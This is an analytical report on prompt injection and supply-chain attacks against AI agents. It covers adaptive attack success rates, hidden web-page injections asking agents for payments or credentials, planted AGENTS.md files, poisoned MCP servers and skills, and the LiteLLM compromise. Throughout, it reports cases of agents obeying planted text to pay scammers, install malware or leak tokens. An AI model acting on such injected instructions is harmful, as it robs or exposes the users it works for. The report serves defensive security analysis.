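Injection success rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than 95 per cent. Much of this variation comes from how many attempts the attacker gets and how freely they can revise a failed one. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attack method, notes that most reported rates come from fixed sets of injections, which real attackers don't have to stick to.

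*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that prompt injections succeed far more often when the attacker can retry and revise them. It tested seven models on 1,024 web tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on between 0.49 and 4 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts at each task and revise the injection in response to the agent, the rate rose to 30.7 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 78.8 and 95.4 per cent for the other five models. A buyer who compared only the results for fixed injections would have chosen GPT-5.5, whose rate was less than a quarter of Sonnet 5's on that test but more than twice Sonnet 5's when the attacker could adapt.

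The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks that tried to change something in an application succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 7.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 40.6 per cent for attacks that only tried to alter its answer. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 28.5 and 81.4 per cent. Making a false payment would count as changing something in an application. But an assistant that can't act without approval could still give the employee false bank details for the caterer, and these models were weakest against attacks on their answers.

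Even 7.9 per cent can result from a low success rate per attempt. If all 64 attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, a 0.13 per cent chance of success on each would have been about enough. Revised attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did badly in *IterInject* (2026), which also revised its injections after each failure. The attacks succeeded in 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1 and 237 of 248 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with two other models in between. By the paper's count, only 19 of the 635 successes across the four models came from the initial wording.

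The best result for defenders comes from a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attack success rate against Sonnet 5 was thus zero in this test, compared with 30.7 per cent in another. The two tests covered different products and tasks, and auto mode added a layer of protection to the model in Anthropic's test.

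Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive but doesn't rule out a profitable attack. If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, as in the worked example, all 720 would still fail about 49 per cent of the time. The result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at which the thief would take in $200,000 from a million sessions. An attacker who can reach millions of sessions can profit from weaknesses too rare to appear in a test of this size.

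| Test | Target | Attempts | Did attackers revise? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, reported by Willison | Three Claude models in auto mode | 720 in total | Not specified in the quoted results | 0% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, original injections | Seven models on web tasks | One per task | No | 0.49–4% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, revised injections | The same seven models | Up to 64 per task | Yes | 30.7–95.4% |
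| *IterInject* | Four open-weight models | Repeated attempts on 248 cases | Yes | 35–96% |

A more capable attacker can also find weaknesses that earlier tests missed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a public contest now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents. Each agent writes an injection, sees how the target responds and revises the text. The agents share notes and can look up the most successful attempts so far.

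They tried this on 100 invented scenarios. In one, an agent is booking a tutoring session when the booking tool returns text meant to make the agent record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. An attack counted as successful only if the target called the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details. The swarm could reliably mislead models that had seemed robust, and every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. A vendor therefore can't assume that last year's test result still holds, even if its own model hasn't changed.

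These attacks had mostly harmless goals, and the researchers switched off the protections that surround Gemini in Google's products. A model that is tricked into recording the wrong vital signs might still refuse to send money to a thief. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals deliberately, to test whether a model obeys the right person separately from whether it knows what is dangerous. They also argue that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they make a ransomware attack.

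Comparisons between tests need care for other reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against comparing models on a test by the security company Gray Swan, partly because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models. Results also depend on the scoring method. In *INFUSE* (2026), the success rate of attacks on undefended agents was 19.6 per cent when a language model judged them and 15.4 per cent when scored by a set of automatic checks. The attacks also made agents worse at their proper tasks. GPT-4o-mini's score for useful work fell from 77.5 to 62.6 per cent, which harms the user but might not benefit the attacker.

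### Can injection be prevented?

David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely preventable the way SQL injection is. In his view, developers can at best make attacks less likely and less damaging. He recommends ordinary software safeguards that restrict what the system can do, and says if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

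Anthropic's staff have been more optimistic. Before the company published its test results, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar later joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe this but wants independent confirmation. He describes a possible attack in which a software package includes instructions to download some files before running the tests, and the download program steals the user's data. Each step looks like normal preparation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise the danger.

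Anthropic's results are good evidence that a well-defended product can resist many current attacks, but they don't refute David C.'s claim that some risk will remain, because no series of failed attacks can show that the risk is zero. The success of Kurakin and colleagues' swarm supports his caution, though it doesn't prove that the problem is permanent. The disagreement has little practical effect for the office assistant. Even a very low success rate could make an attack on millions of sessions profitable, so the vendor still needs to limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

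Evidence on most other safeguards is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues identified 660 pairs in which a source had linked a safeguard to an attack, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 of the tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139, so fewer than 5 per cent of all 660 pairs have direct evidence of strong protection. For example, two tested defences against poisoned documents, one that looked for unusual text and one that reworded the agent's search, gave only limited protection.

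An untested safeguard isn't necessarily weak, and the totals depend on judgement. The two coders initially recorded 412 and 218 safeguards, with only 172 on both lists. Good test results can also mislead if the attacks weren't adapted to the defence. Willison's newsletter describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a 500-participant contest beat all 12.

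Research has also concentrated on keeping attacks out. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues recorded, 388 aim to prevent or detect attacks and 48 aim to contain the damage, through measures such as human approval and restricted permissions. Only 16 deal with repair or recovery, which a company needs once an attack like the fake newsletter has left a false account number in its assistant's memory.

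## Attacks planted in content that agents read

Researchers published the first indirect prompt injections in 2023, as simple demonstrations. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw through which the same kind of attack could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and documents. According to InstaTunnel's blog post *Prompt-to-Insider Threat* (2026), the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and more than 10,000 businesses used the product. The severity score rates what an attacker could do with the flaw. Aim Security's work was a proof of concept, and it isn't evidence that criminals stole data this way.

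The security company Forcepoint has also demonstrated an email with hidden instructions that hijack an email summariser. Real attacks by email may be more common than published reports indicate, because researchers can't search private mailboxes the way they search the web.

Early real-world injections on the web were mostly minor. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, mentions hidden requests in CVs to hire the applicant, hidden requests in academic papers for a good review, and messages meant to keep AI programs from copying a site. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a more clearly criminal case, in which a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden text meant to make an AI ad checker approve the scam.

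The advertiser's page held 24 separate injections meant to get past the check. Some were in invisible type, some were encoded or translated into other languages, and some were assembled by a script after the page had loaded. An ad checker's approval is worth money to a scammer who needs to reach the public, even though the checker can't spend money or open files. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in real use.

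### Google's search of the public web

In the April 2026 post that predicted more attacks on agents, Google also reported a search for injections already planted on web pages. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages, for phrases common in injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

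| Category | What the author wanted an AI system to do |
|---|---|
| Prank | Change its tone, for example by tweeting like a bird |
| Guidance | Add context to its summary of the page |
| Search promotion | Recommend one business over its rivals |
| Deterrence | Stay away from the site, or waste its time on a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Collect private information and send it to the author |
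| Destruction | Delete the files on the user's computer |

Google classed only the last two categories as malicious and found few attempts at data theft. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reported that some of these attempts asked for credentials to be sent to an email address. The example Google published came from a website author running an experiment. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025, and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

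Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. In the first case, one person adding eight pages could account for the whole increase. The figure also doesn't measure how many agents read the pages or obeyed them.

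The attacks may have looked crude partly because the search relied on well-known phrases, and so found authors who use them. It could miss an advertiser who hid every injection in code or assembled it after the page loaded, and it would miss a false fact of the kind that Choi and colleagues planted, which needs no instruction. Google acknowledges that unusual wording could escape its filters. Common Crawl also leaves out sites that require a login or refuse automated visitors, which excludes most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Google set social media aside for a separate study.

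The scan is good evidence that people are planting injections on ordinary websites, but much weaker evidence of how many skilled attackers there are. Google has commercial reasons to say both that attacks are crude and that the threat will get worse, because the first claim helps it sell agents and the second helps it sell security services.

### Ten websites and a $5,000 payment

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Forcepoint published in the same week, describes ten live websites that the company found by searching for similar phrases. Two of the injections were meant to obtain payments, and one was meant to obtain a secret key that gives access to online services. Another contained a command to delete files, and another was meant to send agents to a site's administration page. The other five promoted a site or its author, or were meant to change what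 an assistant would write or make it refuse to answer.

The most striking injection was a hidden comment with a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the payment. Sewani takes this precision as a sign that the author meant it for immediate use and was not just probing. That is possible, but the details took almost no effort to add. Someone could have written the comment as a joke about how easily agents are fooled, or a thief could have thought it worth a try even if hardly any agent can spend $5,000 unsupervised.

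Unit 42 had listed the same website in March, and neither it nor Forcepoint reports an agent that made the payment. Adding the two companies' totals together would count this website twice.

Several of the other injections look like jokes by the sites' owners. One tells assistants that copyright forbids them to answer questions about the page, then asks for a poem about corn. Another tells them to credit the site's author and use the word "cows" often. A third is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise in case someone inspects the code. The page that asks for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may be a puzzle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also describes several of the ten as fairly innocuous.

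Forcepoint ends its post by stating that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". This describes how the attacks are supposed to work, but the post's evidence is text on web pages, with no record of what any agent did after reading it.

Sewani also found similar wording on more than one site and suspects that organised tools were behind it. Site owners could equally have copied the wording from one another, or from articles about prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint sells a product that blocks the addresses on its list, so it has a reason to present all ten as attacks. Some of the ten probably were attempted attacks, but the post doesn't establish how many.

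### Asking for a few dollars

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026 by another security company, Zscaler, describes a campaign that looks more like a business. A website posed as documentation for a Python library. Its owner filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when a developer, or a developer's agent, looked for help. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the normal way to fix an error and offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. A buyer who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake licence key.

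The thief puts the page where coding agents are likely to search and waits, so he doesn't have to work out which companies have agents that can pay. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that requests for $1 to $5 may be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits. A $5 cap on each payment, for instance, wouldn't stop the office assistant from buying a $3 licence. But the thief needs 1,000 of these payments to collect $3,000, so the scheme only pays if it tricks many agents.

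Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same account, each linked to a similar site. One of the sites, a blog about running, had already appeared in Unit 42's report in March, when it offered agents a pair of shoes for $45. The campaign had therefore been active for months, and its owner had at least once asked for more than a tiny sum.

Zscaler also found a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site's hidden text included a false claim that it was the official site and an instruction to list it first in answers to questions about DeBank. An assistant misled by this text could send its user to the fake site.

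To see whether the sites could fool an agent, Zscaler built one with tools for browsing and paying, gave it imaginary money with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid for the licence: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fake DeBank site was less successful, and no model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given a set of sources that left out the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake.

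Zscaler says these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they come from a sandbox. Four out of 26 models also does not mean 15 per cent of agents, because some models have far more users than others and many real agents need approval before they pay.

The thief's cryptocurrency wallet also doesn't show whether any agent paid. All the payments it had received were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. Card payments went through the payment company Stripe, whose records outsiders can't see. The site also showed human visitors the same offer, so even a payment of exactly the right amount could have come from a person.

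Zscaler found a real attempt to take money from agents and showed that some models would have paid, but it didn't identify any actual victims. Zscaler sells software that detects such pages. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses. Anyone who used that entry to count successful attacks would include thefts that Zscaler never documented.

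### Instruction files

Coding agents also read files on the user's computer, some of which are meant to contain instructions. Developers often put a text file called AGENTS.md in a project's folder to tell agents how to work on the project. Agents treat this file as instructions, so an attacker who can plant one doesn't need the model to mistake data for instructions.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers attacked OpenAI's Codex through a software library they had made malicious. The library wrote an AGENTS.md file that led Codex to slow down a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of using a compromised library. That is fair in NVIDIA's scenario, because the attacker could already run code on the machine.

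In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding malicious instructions in a text file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, 2026). The file looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines, but it also contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package called function-color from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The customer's agent was trying to install the package when Forever's software stopped it, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*.

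Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever's researchers assume that a browser saved it from a compromised website, as reported in TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Browsers can save a file to that folder without a click, which the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed with a harmless file. Operating systems prompt the user for permission before running a downloaded program, but there is no reason to do so for plain text.

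Forever then repeated the attack on isolated machines, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package. Codex carried out the instructions in more than 90 per cent of attempts. It also changed its settings for the entire computer, so every later session in any project would run the attacker's command. The attack works only if the user has worked with Codex in the Downloads folder before, because Codex ignores instruction files in untrusted folders.

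Anthropic's Claude Code uses the same file format under another name, and Forever wrote its own version of the file to test it. Claude Code was harder to fool, but about half the time it accepted a change that sent its traffic, including the token that keeps the user logged in, through the researchers' server. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code on the machine during the same session.

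About half of Forever's customers had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions opened a browser. An agent could therefore visit the page that saves the file and later follow its instructions. Forever's customers may not be typical of developers, though, and the company makes its money by monitoring agents. Its report, which Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates to 22 October, attributes the problem to a mismatch between agents and older safeguards, not to a bug in Codex or Claude Code. The researchers say OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, but the two companies could presumably still make their agents ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder.

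This case is stronger evidence than any of the web pages because a real user's agent acted on planted text. It tried to install a malicious package, as the attacker wanted, and only a separate program stopped it. By CISA's standard, this was an attempted attack. The package was part of a malicious campaign that had gone unnoticed on npm for about two years, which links the case to real criminals.

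FixVibeCode's blog post *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* reports a successful attack on a deployed agent. According to the post, in April 2026 the security company Field Effect saw a coding agent read a booby-trapped project, then download and run a program that steals passwords, with less than two minutes between the first download and the theft. This is a second-hand account, so it deserves less weight than a first-hand report with technical details would.

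### What attackers seek and how often they succeed

Unit 42 sorted the injections it detected by their apparent purpose. The largest group, 28.6 per cent, only tried to make an AI system produce nonsense. Another 14.2 per cent tried to destroy data, and 9.5 per cent tried to get past AI moderation, as the scam advertisement did. Unit 42 doesn't say how many injections these shares represent, and it sells protection against them. Even so, its largest category is consistent with Google's finding that many people who plant injections are playing around.

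These are the aims that outsiders have pursued, with the best evidence that any of them worked:

| Aim | Attempts outside laboratories | Best evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | Businesses praising themselves; fake betting and cryptocurrency sites | Two of 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site under some test conditions |
| Approval | A scam advertisement | None confirmed |
| Data | Requests for passwords and secret keys | The EchoLeak demonstration; one second-hand report of a theft |
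| Money | Requests for sums from about $3 to $5,000 | Four of 26 models paid imaginary money |
| Destruction | Commands to delete files or databases | None shown |
| Running the attacker's code | The planted AGENTS.md file | A customer's agent tried to install malware, and other software blocked it |

The lack of proven thefts doesn't show that thefts are rare. Someone who plants text on a website usually can't see which agents read it, and a researcher who finds the text can see even less. The company that owns a hijacked agent might mistake a $3 charge for a normal expense. Attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet.

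One group of researchers got around this by making the agents report back. They searched 6,214 websites of large companies, defence contractors and technology firms for llms.txt files, in which a site's owner explains the site to AI systems. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that on 120 of the sites, these files referred to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. Possible causes include typing errors, abandoned projects and names that an AI system had made up.

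The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. Records of which program had started each installation pointed to coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026).

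This was a demonstration by researchers, and the sites' owners had made honest mistakes, so it doesn't count as a criminal attack. It also gives no success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing. But these agents were doing real work inside companies, and they ran strangers' code without any hidden instructions or clever wording. A criminal who had registered the same names first could have put malware on those machines, so it is hard to attribute the shortage of proven attacks to the agents' caution.

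## Attacks through the tools and software around agents

An agent depends on software that other people write and update, including packages (bundles of reusable code), editor extensions, MCP servers and skills. It also uses stored passwords and access tokens to access other services. An attacker who compromises one of these gets in through a channel the owner already trusts, and may not need to fool the model.

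*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) explains that users find MCP servers in public registries and add them to the program that runs the agent. A company can log each call to an MCP server, but once a skill has loaded, it is hard to tell which later actions the skill caused, according to a Noma Security white paper summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). But many MCP servers fetch their newest version every time the agent loads them, so a publisher can turn a harmless server malicious overnight, while a skill is usually a fixed file that somebody has to update by hand.

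### Four cases from 2025

In July 2025, an attacker got a malicious change into the public code of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, a code editor. The change included a prompt telling Amazon's coding agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installations, and Amazon released the altered version, but said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer had lost anything. The attacker tried to use the agent's ability to run commands, which was convenient but not necessary, since code that can start an agent on someone's computer can usually delete the files itself.

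The next month, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated build system of Nx, a set of tools for building software. They stole a token for publishing to npm and released malicious versions that stayed available for about five hours. The malware collected passwords and keys and posted them in public repositories that it created in the victims' accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. More than 2,000 secrets leaked. If the malware found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q on the machine, it prompted that agent to search the disk for wallets and keys, with the usual permission requests switched off. The agents extended the search at no cost to the attackers, but the theft didn't depend on them, because an ordinary script had already taken many of the tokens.

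Salesloft Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales records. Attackers broke into Salesloft's GitHub account, moved on to Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. In August 2025, they used the tokens to export customers' records, which they searched for passwords. Google's investigators said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The tokens gave the attackers the chatbot's access to Salesforce, so they did not need to trick the chatbot itself.

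The fourth case, postmark-mcp, was the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The package let agents send email through the Postmark service, but Postmark had not published it. After 15 clean versions, the publisher added a line of code that secretly copied him in on every message. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week, but this doesn't show how many were sending real mail through it. The agent's authority mattered because users had trusted it with their email. The attack was ordinary malicious code, and would have worked in any program that used the package to send mail.

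### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

Dozens of agent frameworks rely on LiteLLM to call models from many providers. Attackers seem to have reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran in its automated build process.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the first part of the attack. In late February, attackers exploited a badly configured automated process and stole a privileged token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds, so developers who thought they were using an old, tested version got new malicious code. This code stole credentials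 before running the real scan, so the results looked normal.

BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) notes that more than 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub used the companion tool. Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs and Linux, automatically built and published the malicious version of Trivy without human review.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, including during installation. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets.

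Accounts of how long this lasted differ widely.

| Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Help Net Security | Three hours | Nearly 47,000 |

PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because it runs the registry and quarantined the package. FutureSearch, which discovered the attack, says PyPI quarantined the package at 11:25 UTC. But a timeline in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* shows that FutureSearch opened its public report at 11:48, and PyPI says the first user report arrived at about noon. FutureSearch therefore probably counted only part of the attack. Press reports of nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours seem to combine FutureSearch's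 download count with the longer period.

Even the larger figure counts downloads rather than victims. Build servers may download the same package many times a day, and about 31 per cent of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if a program used the proxy server. But many people could have installed LiteLLM without choosing it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly, and 88 per cent of them allowed a malicious version to be installed. FutureSearch's Callum McMahon came across the malware while testing an MCP plugin for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

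He noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro thinks that if the code had been better, the attackers would still have been stealing secrets unnoticed. Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made installation with fixed versions of its components, were not affected.

### What the thieves did with the keys

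The malware that spread through Trivy contained a comment calling it the "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. Aqua says the label could be a false flag but considers the attribution plausible because the malware resembled the group's earlier tools.

A thief with thousands of stolen keys still has to make money from them. ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a tracker kept by Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz, describes TeamPCP as a broker that passes access to other criminals. According to the tracker's summary of Wiz's investigation, the attackers automatically tested which keys worked, explored the victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours, and then copied code and databases in bulk. SOCRadar reports that a ransomware group called Vect announced that it would attack organisations compromised through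 Trivy and LiteLLM. This division of labour reduces the cash-out problem that Herley describes, because the people who steal the keys don't need to know how to extort a company.

TechNadu's *Cloud Credential Worm ‘PCPJack’ Targets TeamPCP Victims* describes malware that rivals used against machines TeamPCP had already compromised. The malware looked for Anthropic and OpenAI keys, among others. Such keys have resale value because whoever holds one can run models at the owner's expense.

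The LiteLLM malware would have worked on any server with stored credentials, whether or not the server ran an AI agent. On servers running LiteLLM, it was likely to find keys for multiple model providers, because LiteLLM needs keys for all the providers it connects to.

### Did an AI bot carry out the attack?

Help Net Security's article also says that people who updated LiteLLM downloaded "an autonomous attack bot named hackerbot-claw", which needed no human direction after its launch. The first-hand accounts from LiteLLM and FutureSearch don't support this. Both describe a program that steals credentials, not a bot that chooses its own targets.

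In late February, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw automatically attacked several open-source projects, and StepSecurity listed Trivy among the victims. BoostSecurity thinks that another account, MegaGame10418, stole Trivy's token on 27 February and that hackerbot-claw's operator tested it the next day. Its evidence is that Aqua's own service account created branches with robot and lobster emojis in their names, as hackerbot-claw had done elsewhere. McCarthy rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false, and quotes Aqua's finding that the bot behaved differently from the attacker in the other events. The bot's part in the February break-in is disputed, and there is no good evidence that it was inside LiteLLM or carried out the March attack.

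A malicious Trivy extension for code editors made more direct use of agents. It contained prompts for any AI agent on the developer's machine, and one version included instructions to write the agent's findings to a file and upload them with GitHub's command-line tool. The extension was available for about 34 hours, according to stephane-robert.info, but no public repository with the name it specified has been found. Perhaps no agent followed the instructions, or the uploads went to private repositories.

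### Malware that spreads by itself

A stolen publishing token lets an attacker release malicious versions of the owner's packages, which then steal tokens from the people who install them. A worm automates this cycle, which PyPI warns can continue for as long as it yields new credentials.

Two waves of such malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, spread in May and June 2026. SC Media, summarising a roundup by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, reports that Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 packages "representing over 518 million downloads". That figure probably reflects the packages' normal popularity, not the number of infections. OpenAI confirmed that attackers had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited set of credentials. Miasma put back doors in 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

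The worms also abused configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor so that the malware could keep running. A developer who removed the infected package might still run the malware the next time she opened her coding agent. But the worms relied on publishing tokens to spread, as they could have done before agents existed.

TeamPCP named its own campaigns Mini Shai-Hulud after an earlier worm, which McCarthy considers a separate operation. According to his tracker, some malicious releases carried genuine certificates of origin. The attackers had taken control of the build process, so the certificates correctly stated where the software came from but did not show that it was malicious. He also lists two arrests in Perth, Australia, in August 2026. The arrests came months after the thefts, but they suggest that attacks on shared components can carry a real risk of punishment.

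### How many skills and MCP servers are malicious?

ClawHub is a public library of skills for the agent OpenClaw. *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 available in late January 2026, or about 12 per cent. It also reports that Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, had confirmed 1,184 by March, "roughly one in five". But according to the same article, the library had already grown to more than 10,700 skills, which would make the share about 11 per cent. The article is a second-hand account, and at least one of its figures must be wrong or refer to a different total.

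Other audits show why the definition matters. Snyk found that 1,467 skills, 36.82 per cent of its sample, had at least one security flaw, but these flaws included careless mistakes such as leaving a password in the text. Its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. SpiderRating, a small company that scans agent software, flagged 552 skills for critical problems. After a language model had reviewed them, the company confirmed only 42 as malicious, about 0.4 per cent of all the skills it covered. Scanners easily confuse a skill that carries out an attack with one that teaches an agent to recognise attacks.

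The largest study is by Ox Security, which sells software security products. It analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) appeared in 22 per cent of flagged MCP servers and 26 per cent of flagged skills.

These are shares of the components that Ox had already found suspicious, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are malicious. For example, if Ox had examined 50,000 MCP servers and flagged 500, the 110 containing injection or poisoning would be 22 per cent of the flagged servers but 0.22 per cent of all those examined. Nobody can calculate the real rate without the number of flagged items.

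The figures are more useful for showing how the attacks work. Among flagged MCP servers, 16 per cent ran code as soon as someone installed or imported them, the classic method of malicious packages. None of the flagged skills did so, but 44 per cent contained instructions for the agent to send data out. Some of those may have been legitimate, since a skill for posting reports has to send data out. Even so, a scanner that checks only for malicious code would miss attacks written entirely in prose.

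Ox also found that 82 per cent were malicious in the first version it saw. A server that becomes malicious after 15 clean releases, as postmark-mcp did, may therefore be unusual, and comparing each version with the last one would miss most of the attacks. And 67 per cent ran on the publisher's own machines, where outsiders cannot check the code.

A smaller scan by Northecho found no confirmed tool poisoning in 1,139 MCP servers. For a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.26 per cent. But the sample was not random, and Northecho could scan only servers whose code it could download, so it would have missed malicious servers that exist only on a publisher's machines. Both studies can be right if poisoned servers are rare and mostly hosted privately.

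In a test by OX Security, nine of 11 MCP marketplaces listed a malicious server without review. An attacker can also take over an abandoned listing. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that more than 2 per cent of the 5,095 host names in three registries no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, and a buyer could impersonate the old server to every agent still set up to use it.

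Once connected, a malicious server can exploit permissions that the user gave for something else. Ox showed this with Claude Code and an older model, Haiku 3.5. The server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested the kind of file that stores passwords and got it without a second permission prompt. Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented.

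### Agent platforms open to the internet

Attackers can also break into the servers where companies run agents. In April 2025, researchers published details of a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, that let strangers run code on a server without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May, so attackers had started using it within about four weeks. They may have started much sooner, because the catalogue records when CISA listed a flaw, not when attacks began.

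A flaw in nginx-ui, a control panel for web servers, was even simpler to exploit. The panel had an MCP interface that let agents manage the server, and one of the interface's two web addresses didn't require a login. It checked only whether the visitor was on an approved list, and it treated an empty list as permission for everyone. An attacker could take over the server with two requests. getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental* reports that real attackers exploited the flaw and that about 2,600 servers were exposed, though not necessarily breached, before the 27-character fix.

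Attackers with a working exploit can compromise many systems quickly. An earlier TeamPCP campaign against Next.js, a common framework for building websites, compromised 59,000 systems in 33 hours, according to an analysis cited in McCarthy's tracker. Agent platforms have far fewer installations, but an automated search could cover them just as quickly.

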